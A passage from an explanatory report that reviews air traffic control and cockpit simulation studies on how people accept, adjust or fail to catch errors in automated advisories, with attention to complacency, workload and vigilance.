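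The controllers rated their workload every two minutes on a ten-point scale. Ratings climbed steeply with traffic, but Hah and colleagues found no significant difference between runs with and without advisories. This is weak evidence that advisories have no effect on workload, because the sample was small, the airspace was unfamiliar, and all the controllers said they had too little training with the tool. Ratings fell faster from day to day when advisories were available. The researchers expected that with more practice, controllers would find the work easier with advisories than without them, but the experiment was too short to test this.

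Advisories had a much clearer effect on how early controllers resolved conflicts. The traffic included 22 conflicts that would have led to a loss of separation if nobody had acted. Without advisories, controllers made the change that resolved the conflict an average of 6.4 minutes before the expected loss. The average was 9.0 minutes when the associate had advisories and 8.5 when both controllers did.

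The researchers did not analyse how often controllers accepted the advisories, so it is less clear why controllers acted sooner. They may have adopted the recommended solutions, or they may have used the menus to understand the traffic and then made their own decisions, as some of NASA's controllers apparently did. Radar controllers opened the relevant menus about 27 times per run with advisories and 18 times without, while associates opened them about 33 times with advisories and 21 times without. They spent only four or five seconds in a menu on average, which fits either explanation.

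One controller complained about the effect on attention: "It hurts your scan because you rely on it too much." The researchers recorded eye movements, which could be used to test this, but had not analysed them when they published the report. They warned that the complicated menus might draw controllers' eyes away from the rest of the traffic.

The software in the experiment repeatedly suggested altitudes meant for traffic going the other way, although nobody had planted this bad advice. Eastbound aircraft fly at odd-numbered altitudes (in thousands of feet) and westbound aircraft at even ones, but the software did not account for this rule when it ranked its solutions.

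According to Hah and colleagues, controllers avoided these altitudes whenever the software recommended them. In one example, the controller opened the menu, disliked the suggested altitude, and after about 13 seconds switched to another menu to pick a different one. The controller sent the new instruction to the aircraft 32 seconds after starting. The researchers estimated that a correct recommendation would have saved about 20 seconds.

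Taken literally, that is a catch rate of 100%, but the report doesn't give the number of wrong altitudes that appeared or describe a systematic search for any that controllers missed. These errors were also very easy to spot, because controllers use the odd-and-even rule all the time and could check it from one number and the aircraft's direction. In at least one menu, the software also displayed a wrong-way altitude in yellow.

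Other objections were harder to settle. Controllers disliked solutions that turned an aircraft in front of crossing traffic, even when the software predicted enough space, because they prefer to turn it behind. Hah and colleagues accept that such solutions may be valid, but note that the software predicts an aircraft's position along its path less accurately than its drift to either side. Passing in front depends heavily on the first prediction, so a controller who rejects such a solution, though it is technically valid, may be sensibly allowing for error.

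## Simulations in which the automation offered a solution unasked

The MUFASA project gave controllers advice they had not asked for. A suggested solution appeared on the display with a beep, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Sixteen controllers accepted 337 of 512 advisories, or 65.8%. They thought the advice came from automation, but every advisory replayed a solution that a human controller had worked out earlier, and in half the cases it was the same controller who was now judging it.

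The researchers wanted to know whether controllers reject good advice because it comes from a machine. This is hard to test with real software, because a controller who rejects its advice may distrust automation or may just prefer a different solution. The researchers replayed controllers' own solutions, hoping to remove the difference in preference and see whether any resistance remained.

### How the researchers disguised the solutions

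*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013), by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, reports the main results. Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), gives the full account. The volunteers came from the control centre at Shannon in Ireland. Twelve worked en route traffic, three were finishing their en route training, and one worked in a tower. They averaged 2.5 years of experience.

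In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts by hand. Each run lasted two minutes and contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, surrounded by other traffic. The simulator ran at four times normal speed and kept every aircraft at the same altitude, so controllers could use only turns and speed changes. The researchers built four traffic situations and made four versions of each by rotating the map and renaming its waypoints, so each controller faced every conflict four times, but it looked different each time.

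The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recordings into advisories, and the controllers came back in the fourth week. Half the advisories were conformal, meaning that they repeated the controller's own solution to the same conflict. The rest repeated a colleague's solution that also worked but moved a different aircraft or used a different kind or direction of manoeuvre. For example, a controller who had turned a westbound aircraft to the right in the first week might be advised in the fourth to make the same right turn, with the aircraft now flying south, or to slow the other aircraft down, as a colleague had done. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

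The display drew the suggested heading or speed in orange on a ring around the aircraft. Red and yellow segments of the ring marked headings that would lead to a conflict within about five minutes, so a controller could see at a glance whether a suggested turn pointed into a clear part of the ring. Much of the remaining review was deciding whether the suggestion was a good way to solve the problem.

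The 512 decisions come to 32 per controller, but Westin describes only 16 runs with advice for each controller. Perhaps each controller worked through the set twice, once under management by consent and once under management by exception.

### What controllers accepted, and how quickly

Each row of this table covers 256 decisions:

| Advisories | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
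| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Heavy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

Both differences in acceptance were statistically significant. Westin compared each controller's decisions between conditions, so a few unusually agreeable controllers can't account for the differences. Controllers also responded significantly faster to their own solutions, while the effect of traffic on response time fell just short of significance.

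Controllers took 4.7 seconds on average to accept an advisory and 6.9 seconds to reject one. Accepting an advisory settled the conflict, but a controller inclined to reject it probably wanted a better solution in mind first. The extra two seconds may therefore have been spent thinking about alternatives rather than checking the advice more carefully.

Controllers were slowest when they rejected a colleague's solution, taking 7.2 seconds, compared with 6.0 seconds when they rejected one of their own. Westin had expected them to reject a colleague's solution especially quickly, because a poor match should be easy to spot. The slower response suggests that they usually gave unfamiliar advice some thought before turning it down. But response times ranged from 0.6 to 14.6 seconds, and a controller who responded in 0.6 seconds can't have done much more than react.

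### Why controllers accepted more in heavy traffic

Controllers accepted more advice in heavy traffic (8 to 14 aircraft in the sector) than in light traffic (3 to 8). Westin suggests that this was due to premature closure, a tendency to stop evaluating too early under time pressure. Several controllers similarly said that under a high workload they felt driven by the display, became reactive and cut short their assessment of conflicts.

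Another possibility is that help is worth more when a controller is busy. Westin cites earlier research for this when explaining why the experiment varied the traffic. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, also write that controllers under time pressure generally prefer any workable solution. On this account, a busy controller sees that the advisory isn't ideal, judges it good enough and moves on to the next aircraft.

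Both explanations predict a higher approval rate in heavy traffic, but they have different implications for oversight. A controller who starts accepting solutions that are good enough rather than the best may still reject a turn that leads into another aircraft, while one who stops evaluating early may approve it.

After each run, controllers also rated their agreement with the advisory from 1 to 100. They rated their own solutions higher than their colleagues', by 0.61 standard deviations in light traffic but only 0.33 in heavy traffic. The gap would probably narrow if busy controllers were looking less closely, but this change could be due to chance.

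The controllers' decisions, however, suggest that they still noticed what kind of solution they had been given when they were busy. The gap in acceptance between their own solutions and their colleagues' was slightly larger in heavy traffic. The gap in response time also grew, from 0.7 seconds to 1.3, though again this could be chance.

The comparison is also flawed because the two heavy-traffic situations contained different conflicts from the two light-traffic ones. In Westin's later analysis of the hand-solved runs, 15 and 16 of the 16 controllers consistently had the same aircraft pass in front in the heavy-traffic conflicts, but only 6 and 11 did in the light-traffic conflicts. A colleague's solution to a heavy-traffic conflict may therefore have been closer to what the controller wanted anyway.

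The controllers also handled the light-traffic conflicts earlier. Working by hand, they solved one of them before any warning appeared 80% of the time and the other 61% of the time, but in heavy traffic they usually acted after the warning. If they behaved similarly in the final week, they would more often have had their own solution in mind when an advisory arrived in light traffic, and so had more reason to reject it. Workload may still have contributed, but an experiment would have to vary the traffic around one fixed conflict to show how much.

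In NASA's 2012 trial, by contrast, the controllers with the most conflicts asked for advice least. Even if the reason was workload rather than personal habit, the two results are compatible. The need to save effort could lead busy controllers both to request advice less often and to accept more of the advice that arrives unrequested.

### Why consent and exception looked the same

MUFASA tested both management by consent and management by exception, with the same 15-second limit. Westin found no detectable difference between the two and combined their results.

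Both arrangements gave controllers the same advisory and the same two buttons. They differed only when the 15 seconds ran out, which controllers seldom let happen. Westin came to doubt that this kind of distinction between levels of automation is much use for designing systems.

The result applies to a controller who is at the screen, alerted by a beep and dealing with one planned conflict in a two-minute run. It doesn't show that the choice between consent and exception is unimportant over a whole shift, because the experiment gave controllers little chance to be absent or distracted.

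### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 (25%) of the 256 replays of their own solutions. The instructions may have contributed, since the researchers told controllers that an advisory would always solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. The researchers also investigated inconsistency, resistance to advice from a machine, and difficulty understanding the displayed advisory as possible explanations.

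The Shannon recordings are good evidence that controllers were inconsistent. Westin went back to them and found 32 different solutions in 63 attempts at one of the four conflicts, counting which aircraft the controller moved and how. Only one of the 16 controllers repeated the same details in at least three attempts out of four. They were more consistent about the general form of a solution. In three of the four conflicts, at least 13 controllers were consistent about which aircraft should pass in front.

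The researchers defined a conformal advisory by the choice of aircraft and the type and direction of manoeuvre. Controllers often changed these between attempts, so a replay could easily show a solution that the controller would not have chosen again. With this much variation, a 25% rejection rate is not very surprising. Controllers probably accepted many replays that differed from what they would have done that day.

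In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, presented in December 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested all three explanations with 14 Swedish participants, five experienced controllers and nine trainees. Everyone first solved the same right-angle conflict by hand four times. Seven consistently sent the aircraft they moved first behind the other one, four sent it in front, and three did each twice. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody named sending that aircraft behind as their preferred solution, which suggests that participants' accounts of their own methods were not always reliable.

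To test whether the five experienced controllers resisted advice because it came from a machine, the researchers showed them similar advice under two labels. In one session the researchers attributed the advice to another controller, and in the other to automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, so the label could hardly have affected acceptance. It did slightly affect their answers to a questionnaire, in which they tended to describe the supposedly human advice as safer and closer to what they would have done.

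These controllers seem to have accepted nearly everything as a matter of policy. Two of the five said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. A participant explained, "Had no reason to distrust them." According to Westin's thesis, "all participants did not inspect the conflict" before accepting an advisory, which could mean that none did or that some did not. If none did, the study is a small but clear example of experienced professionals, who had 30 seconds to answer, approving advisories without review.

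It was also reasonable behavior, because the researchers had told the controllers that every advisory was safe, and nothing in the session contradicted this. A controller who believed it could gain little by checking, except perhaps a more elegant solution.

The nine trainees received advice on the same conflict in the same traffic, and accepted 26 of 36 advisories (72%). They used two versions of the display. One marked the headings blocked at the aircraft's current speed, and the other marked the headings blocked at every speed it could fly. The trainees thought the fuller version made it easier to understand why the system had suggested a solution, but found it more cluttered. They accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each version.

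In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016), the trainees accepted 14 of the 18 conformal advisories and 12 of the other 18, a difference that was not statistically significant. A gap of two decisions neither confirms nor contradicts the Shannon result. Of the three explanations for why controllers rejected their own solutions, inconsistency has the best support, partly because the tests of the other two were so small.

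### MAHALO and the option to edit

MAHALO, a later European project, used computer models to generate the advice and let controllers edit it. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report its trials in 2022 with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They analysed data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy with an average of 21 years' experience and 14 in Sweden with an average of 17. These controllers were far more experienced than those at Shannon.

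Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- **Personal advice** imitated the individual controller. There was too little data to train a reliable model for each person, so the researchers built these advisories from patterns in the controller's six attempts at each conflict.
- **Group advice** came from a neural network that had learned from the controllers' combined solutions.
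- **Optimised advice** ignored what controllers preferred. It came from an algorithm that tried to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn for one aircraft in each planned conflict. They could accept the turn, adjust it by a few degrees, reverse it, or replace it with a climb or descent. In Sweden they could also reject the advice, which allowed them to move the other aircraft instead.

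A controller in MUFASA who liked an advisory but wanted five degrees more had to accept it unchanged or reject it. Some of the 175 rejections in that experiment may have been over differences this small. Westin and colleagues don't give an overall acceptance rate for MAHALO, but any rate would depend on how they counted small adjustments to advisories. A log that records only "accepted as proposed" would make these controllers look much more sceptical than they were.

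The researchers used two conflicts in each country, one with the aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and one at 134 degrees. The typical responses were as follows, with the last column showing the gap that the optimised advice aimed to leave between the aircraft:

| Trial | Personal advice | Group advice | Optimised advice | Gap aimed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Nudged | Nudged | Accepted as given | 6.6 nautical miles |
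| Italy, 134° | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | 7.7 nautical miles |
| Sweden, 68° | Accepted as given | Nudged or adjusted | Often nudged | 10.7 nautical miles |
| Sweden, 134° | Accepted as given | Accepted as given | Often nudged or adjusted | 10.5 nautical miles |

Personal advice did well in Sweden. But in the 68-degree conflict in Italy, controllers preferred the optimised advice. With the simplest display, they even rated it as more like their own approach than the advice meant to imitate them.

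One reason is that the personal advice often imitated controllers poorly. Six attempts are not many to learn from, and most controllers varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left. The optimised advice also differed between the two countries because the researchers gave the algorithm different options. In Italy it appeared early, with a turn of about 15 degrees that left a little more than the required 5 miles between aircraft. In Sweden it came later than most controllers would have acted and left about twice the required gap. The Italian version happened to suit controllers better.

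Westin and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap is especially important to controllers. They split the controllers in each trial into two halves by how close their usual gap was to the one in the optimised advice. The half with the closer match generally responded more favourably. Seven measures, four trials and three versions of the display allowed 84 comparisons between the halves. About four would reach significance by chance, and 11 did, one of them in the opposite direction. The pattern is probably real, but any single significant result could easily be due to chance.

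### Why more information sometimes lowered acceptance

The simplest of the three displays drew a line for the suggested turn. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that other traffic blocked, and the third also added a written explanation, including the target gap. The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. They found no overall effect, and the results leaned slightly the other way.

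Westin and colleagues found, with some exceptions, that more information tended to make responses less favourable among controllers whose habits were far from the optimised advice, but not among those whose habits were close to it. Suppose a controller usually leaves 6 miles between aircraft and the software suggests a turn that will leave 10. If the display shows only a line, the turn looks reasonable and the controller may well accept it. If the display also gives the distance, the controller can see that the aircraft will fly further out of its way than necessary, and trims the turn. A controller who usually leaves 10 miles is happier to accept the turn after seeing the same figure.

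A fall in the approval rate can therefore indicate better review. These controllers changed the advice because they understood it. An organisation that judged the display by how often controllers accepted its advice might remove the information that let them disagree.

Cocchioni and colleagues come close to recommending this when they conclude from the same trials that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. That may be true if the aim is acceptance. But part of a reviewer's job is to find out whether the system is doing the right thing, so the reviewer can't assume the answer when deciding how much information to look at. Their narrower suggestion, that a controller short of time may need only the size of the resulting gap, is easier to defend because the gap is a single number that bears directly on safety.

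### No wrong advice to catch

All the advisories in MUFASA were workable by design. The researchers took them from solutions that had already succeeded and told the controllers that the advisories would solve the conflict. The share of bad proposals, *p* in the earlier formula, was therefore zero, so the approval rate was one minus the false rejection rate, and the catch rate is undefined. Controllers rejected 34.2% of the advisories overall, 43.0% in light traffic and 25.4% in heavy traffic.

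This also limits what the traffic result can show. Controllers rejected fewer sound solutions in heavy traffic, which is an improvement if false rejections are the only measure. They may also have become less likely to stop an unsafe solution, but MUFASA had no way to measure that.

MAHALO has much the same limit, as Westin and colleagues describe no deliberately wrong advisories. The optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft well over the 5-mile minimum apart, and the personal advice followed patterns in the controllers' own solutions. The group model was working software that could have made mistakes, but the results don't report how many advisories would have led to a loss of separation, or how controllers responded to any.

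In the trials, controllers corrected advice that was safe but inefficient. In the 134-degree conflict in Sweden, with the fullest display, controllers whose habits were furthest from the optimised advice changed the planned gap by a median of 3.2 miles, usually making it smaller. To reduce the gap, they had to notice that the software was leaving more room than they wanted. Neither project tested the different task of noticing when the software has left too little.

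## Experiments on attention and on catching the automation's errors

To find out whether people catch automation's mistakes, researchers have to make the automation fail. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers software that pointed out conflicts. The controllers did better with the software when it was reliable, but when it was unreliable, they detected one particular conflict better without it.

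A controller might miss the two airliners from the worked example, after the software fails to flag them, for several reasons. The controller's attention may have faded after forty quiet minutes. Or the controller may be alert but watching other aircraft, because the software usually finds the conflicts and there is other work to do. Or the controller may have looked straight at the two airliners without working out where they were going, because that had become the software's job. These problems need different remedies. A break may restore fading attention, but a controller who never worked out where the aircraft were going still won't know after a break.

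### A conflict that the software missed

Metzger and Parasuraman tested fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, one of the proposals for letting pilots choose their own routes. In the first experiment, the software was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and lowered their mental workload. In the second, the software was inaccurate, and the controllers did better working by hand. That comparison rests on one conflict, which is a narrow basis because how easy a conflict is to see depends on the angle of the paths and what else is happening.

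Despite this result, controllers may still detect more conflicts overall with such software. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers working by hand detect 95% of conflicts. With the software, they detect 99% of the conflicts it flags but only 70% of those it misses. If it flags a share *r* of all conflicts, they detect 0.99*r* + 0.70(1 − *r*) in total, which exceeds 95% when *r* is above about 86%. If the software flags 99% of conflicts, controllers overlook about 13 in every 1,000, compared with 50 by hand. The airspace is much safer, but the controllers have become worse at catching the software's errors, and catching those errors is the main reason for keeping them there.

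Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found a similar pattern in simulated airspace where some aircraft manoeuvred freely and were not the controller's responsibility. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. The controllers seem to have noticed the problem, since they felt more confident about managing without the imperfect automation than without the reliable automation.

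Automation that missed conflicts seemed to hurt performance slightly more than automation that raised false alarms, though the evidence for a difference was marginal. A difference would make sense, because a false alarm directs the controller to two aircraft to check, but when the automation misses a conflict, the controller has to search the whole sector.

Rovira and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements and found no difference in how much controllers looked at the freely manoeuvring aircraft. This doesn't rule out that automation freed up attention, because controllers had little reason to watch aircraft that were not their responsibility and could easily have directed their spare attention elsewhere.

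### Pilots who agreed to faulty plans

Airline pilots answering a clearance have a task closer to approving a plan. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different fault, and the pilots could refuse the automation's proposed actions or intervene in them.

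Olson and Sarter call these faults "conflicts", though they have nothing to do with two aircraft coming too close. In an earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), they describe two kinds:

- **Goal faults** are in the clearance itself. It may break a rule, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft.
- **Implementation faults** arise when the automation carries out the clearance. It may do less than the pilot expects, or more, or do the job in an unwanted way.

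The pilots often missed the faults and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly with implementation faults, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits programmed for the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. Pilots often don't notice the deletion, even though air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those limits if the new runway is parallel to the old one.

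Olson's explanation is that pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved from scanning all their instruments to checking particular ones to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect. A pilot who checks for the new runway will find it, and has no reason to check altitude limits that nobody asked the computer to change. The branch deletion in the worked example may be a similar fault, with the agent doing more than the programmer meant.

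So a reviewer can miss faults without being bored. Long uneventful waits are an unlikely cause of the misses, because descent is a busy part of a flight and every descent in the experiment contained a fault. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and say the pilots had difficulty predicting what it would do. This supports the idea that reviewers miss errors because they have no picture of their own to compare with the machine's plan.

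The way a clearance gets into the flight computer may also affect what pilots notice. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, probably part of the same research, in which one system loaded clearances automatically. Pilots using it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice that a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to respond or did the wrong thing, such as looking for a fault in the autopilot. Typing in the altitude by hand presumably gives pilots a reason to read it.

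Pilots in the cockpit experiment also missed more faults under time pressure. MUFASA couldn't show whether controllers who accepted more advice in heavy traffic were checking it less, because none of the advice was wrong. Heavy traffic in a sector isn't the same as time pressure in a cockpit, but the busy controllers may well have been checking less too.

Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), reports that high trust in air traffic control contributed to poor detection, and so did low trust in the automation. Pilots who trust the controller might not look closely at a clearance. The second result is puzzling because, if automation complacency were the explanation, people who distrust the automation should check it more and catch more. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted it also understood it less well, and so had a poorer idea of what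 it should do.

### What people know about the traffic when the software fails

Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty of taking over from failed automation. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* describes its main suspected cause as a loss of situation awareness, roughly a person's knowledge of what is happening and what will happen next.

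Arathi Sethumadhavan, a psychologist at Texas Tech University, tested this with 72 people whom she trained to use a simple air traffic simulator. As Wood (2009) reports in *Less automation better for controllers*, there were four groups with different amounts of help:

| Group | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Colour coding | Showed altitudes in different colours |
| Highlighting | Marked possible collisions |
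| Recommendations | Suggested ways to avoid them |
| Automatic resolution | Resolved them itself |

The simulation froze at random times, and participants had to recreate the screen from memory, including each aircraft's position, altitude, heading, destination and call sign. The colour-coding group did far better than the other three. Participants who had more automation were worse at detecting collisions when it failed.

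Sethumadhavan expected one failure to make people more cautious, so she gave them another scenario in which the automation failed again. The groups with more automation still knew less about the traffic and were slower to detect the second failure. This result fits better with people having lost track of the traffic than with excessive trust alone, because the first failure should have reduced their trust but wouldn't have helped them know where the aircraft were.

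The memory test may have favoured the colour-coding group, since colours could make altitudes easier to remember. The large gap in memory was between that group and all the others, so people may start to lose track of traffic once software finds the conflicts for them, even before it suggests solutions.

A larger experiment partly supports Sethumadhavan's result. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) studied 204 students at the University of Western Australia. For half the students, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student had to work out which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both versions failed on the same 6 of 30 conflicts, spread over 90 minutes.

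Students with automatic resolution took 12.1 seconds longer than the other students to deal with the conflicts that the software had missed, but they did not miss significantly more of these conflicts. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers about 1.6 miles in that time, about a third of the 5-mile minimum separation.

The students with highlighting also raised more false alarms about pairs that would pass safely, so they may have been quicker partly because they had a lower threshold for stepping in, and not only because they knew the traffic better. No group worked entirely by hand, so the experiment compares two kinds of automation but doesn't test whether people do worse with automation than without it.

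### Attention that follows the highlighting

Highlighting can also lead people away from a problem. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, gave 192 participants software that highlighted conflicts and near-misses, resolved conflicts automatically, or did both. It failed once for each person. The table compares how many people missed the failure, taking automatic resolution alone as the baseline:

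| Software's job | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve | Resolution | Baseline |
| Highlight and resolve | Resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlight and resolve | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlight | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

When the resolution failed but the highlighting still worked, people also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than the baseline group. The highlighting directed them to the aircraft that the software had neglected, whereas failed highlighting directed them elsewhere.

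Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants relied too heavily on the highlighting to tell them where to look. This is the clearest support for the idea that people miss errors because their attention is elsewhere. The worst result came from software that only highlighted aircraft and left people to solve every conflict themselves, which goes against a simple rule that more automation makes people worse at catching failures.

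In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, failed highlighting did much less harm. The number of failures may explain the difference. Griffiths's students faced six, so they had a chance to learn that dangerous pairs could go unmarked, whereas Bowden's participants faced only one. Sethumadhavan's participants didn't seem to learn much from a single failure, so learning may take several.

It is harder to say whether these people were complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring that falls below a suitable rate and leads to a failure in performance. Someone whose software marks nearly every conflict would waste time by studying unmarked pairs as carefully as marked ones. To conclude from a missed failure that the person checked too little, a researcher has to work out how much checking would have been best, given how often the software fails and what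 else needs doing.

Griffiths and colleagues' results suggest that overload can be as much of a problem as boredom. Every three minutes they paused the simulation and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue and trust from 1 to 10. They then compared the ratings before each failure with the student's own average:

- One extra point of workload divided the odds of catching the missed conflict by 1.75. For a student who would normally catch 80%, that means about 70%.
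- One extra point of fatigue divided the odds by 1.40, which would bring 80% down to about 74%.
- One extra point of trust multiplied the odds by 1.36.

The workload result fits the idea that busy people have less attention left for checking the software. The trust result, like the one in Olson's dissertation, is the opposite of what we would expect if trust made people complacent. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students whose trust rose may have become better at predicting what the software would do.

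Neither result is secure. An earlier experiment by the same group, with 102 people using the automatic-resolution software, found that rising trust made people slower to catch failures and that workload made no difference. The 2025 experiment replicated neither finding. An organisation using such ratings to decide when a reviewer needs help could easily be relying on a pattern that won't replicate.

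People can also keep making their own judgements when a machine advises them. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, published in *Psychological Science*, models how they do this. Each of 24 participants made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close, either unaided or with advice that was right 90% of the time. In the model, which closely fitted their decisions, people use advice by holding back the answer it contradicts, instead of copying it. Participants had to answer for every pair, which probably kept them looking at the aircraft, but a person supervising software that resolves conflicts by itself can let hundreds go by without judging any.

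### Brain recordings and eye movements

None of the experiments above shows directly that attention fades over time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) distinguishes this decline from complacency. Both lead to missed errors, so telling them apart requires measuring attention as well as mistakes.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues measured attention in 14 professional air traffic controllers from Italy (*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, 2019). The controllers supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport for 45 minutes. Software managed most of the roughly 100 aircraft, and the researchers told the controllers to step in only if aircraft were in danger of losing separation. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, which the researchers converted into an index of vigilance. The average index fell by 49.9% between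 the first five minutes and the last five.

In another 45-minute run, the software checked every five minutes whether the index had shown mostly low vigilance, and if so it returned some of the work to the controller. The controller then had to accept incoming aircraft by hand, give more of the speed and altitude instructions, and answer questions about the traffic. The software also began to highlight aircraft that the controller hadn't looked at for a while. In this run the index fell by only 21.4%, and it indicated low vigilance 39% of the time, compared with 60% under fixed automation. The researchers varied the order of the two runs, so practice or tiredness can't easily explain the difference.

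The 49.9% fall is less informative than it looks because of how the researchers built the index. They recorded each controller during a separate, monotonous 15-minute run and trained software to distinguish the first five minutes, when they asked two questions about the traffic, from the last five. They assumed that vigilance was high in the first period and low in the last. A low score therefore means that a controller's brain activity resembles activity recorded at the end of a short, dull run, so some decline over a longer dull session is almost inevitable.

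The difference between the two runs is better evidence, since the same index was applied to both. But when the software returned tasks, the controllers again had questions to answer and things to do, much as they did at the start of the training recording. The index may therefore have partly measured how active they were, and an active person can still miss a fault.

The eye movements are hard to interpret too. Controllers looked at new aircraft slightly sooner in the run with returned tasks, but for part of that run they had to accept new aircraft by hand, which is difficult to do without looking at them. They also shifted their gaze slightly less often than under fixed automation. The researchers had planned to treat frequent shifts as a sign of vigilance, but afterwards suggested that the extra shifts under fixed automation might have been aimless. Looking in the right place also doesn't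 guarantee catching an error. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of pilots who opened the page containing evidence of an error still missed it.

Di Flumeri and colleagues could not measure the controllers' performance because the software was doing the work, so they can't say whether returning tasks to the controllers helped them catch more of its errors. They also point out that they didn't test returning tasks at random times. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the brain recordings helped or whether any regular activity would have done as well.

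Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) used brain recordings for the opposite purpose in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*. Twelve student controllers worked with automation that switched on when their brain activity indicated a high workload. It came on mostly in demanding periods and reduced their workload. If both overload and inactivity make people miss errors, a system might need to take work away at some times and give it back at others. Neither experiment tested whether this helps people catch faulty automation.

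A more recent study recorded brain activity while the automation was malfunctioning. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, analysed data from 17 professional controllers in Toulouse. Each controller worked for eight minutes with advanced automation, eight with tools like today's, and eight with the advanced automation again, this time with faults. For example, the software marked a conflict as under its control but did nothing about it.

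Borghini and colleagues estimated workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort from the recordings. Controllers scored highest in the periods when these five measures influenced one another most. The performance score was an expert's rating divided by the controller's rating of their own work, multiplied by how quickly the controller answered a question on the screen. It did not count the malfunctions that controllers caught. If an expert gives two equally quick controllers a 4, the one who rates their own work at 2 scores twice as high as the one who rates it at 4. The faulty phase always came last, so any effect of the malfunctions could also be due to tiredness. The study is better evidence of how mental states vary together than of whether controllers notice broken software.

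### Failures in the simulator and failures at work

Failures were common in most of these experiments. Griffiths's students faced one every 15 minutes on average, and Olson and Sarter's pilots faced a fault on every descent. By contrast, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. Someone who supervised such a system for a 40,000-hour career would have about a 1 in 250 chance of ever seeing it fail.

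Conflict software errs much more often than that, as NASA's controllers found when they overrode false alerts. But a controller who sees harmless errors every day may never have seen the software miss a dangerous conflict. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though they still did worse than people working by hand. If that pattern extends to very reliable systems, people at work will be less likely to catch a rare and dangerous failure than people in most of these experiments were. Bowden's design, with one failure per person, comes closest to this situation, but an hour or so of correct behaviour can't build as much trust as years of it.

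The participants' inexperience could bias the results the other way. Griffiths's students and Sethumadhavan's trainees lacked a controller's knowledge of traffic, and a professional might spot a conflict that both they and the automation missed. But Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers and Olson and Sarter's pilots were experienced and also had trouble, so expertise evidently doesn't remove the problem. It is hard to say how much it helps, because no experiment here compared experts and novices on the same failures.

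The short sessions are a particular weakness for claims about fading attention. The longest run with professional controllers and brain recordings lasted 45 minutes, so it can't show what happens late in a night shift or whether controllers who supervise the same software every day learn to pace themselves.

Real errors can also be a matter of degree. *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013) examines a NASA simulation in which software recommended speeds to help aircraft arrive at a point on time. Errors in the wind forecast and in the assumed performance of the aircraft made the recommendations more or less inaccurate. It is easy to count who catches a missed conflict, but if a recommended speed is slightly too high because the wind has changed, someone must first decide how large the error has to be before accepting it counts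 as a miss. Hunt also found that controllers' trust in the software was distinct from how they used it, so asking reviewers whether they trust a system can't replace observing what they do with its advice.

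## Records from working control rooms and field trials

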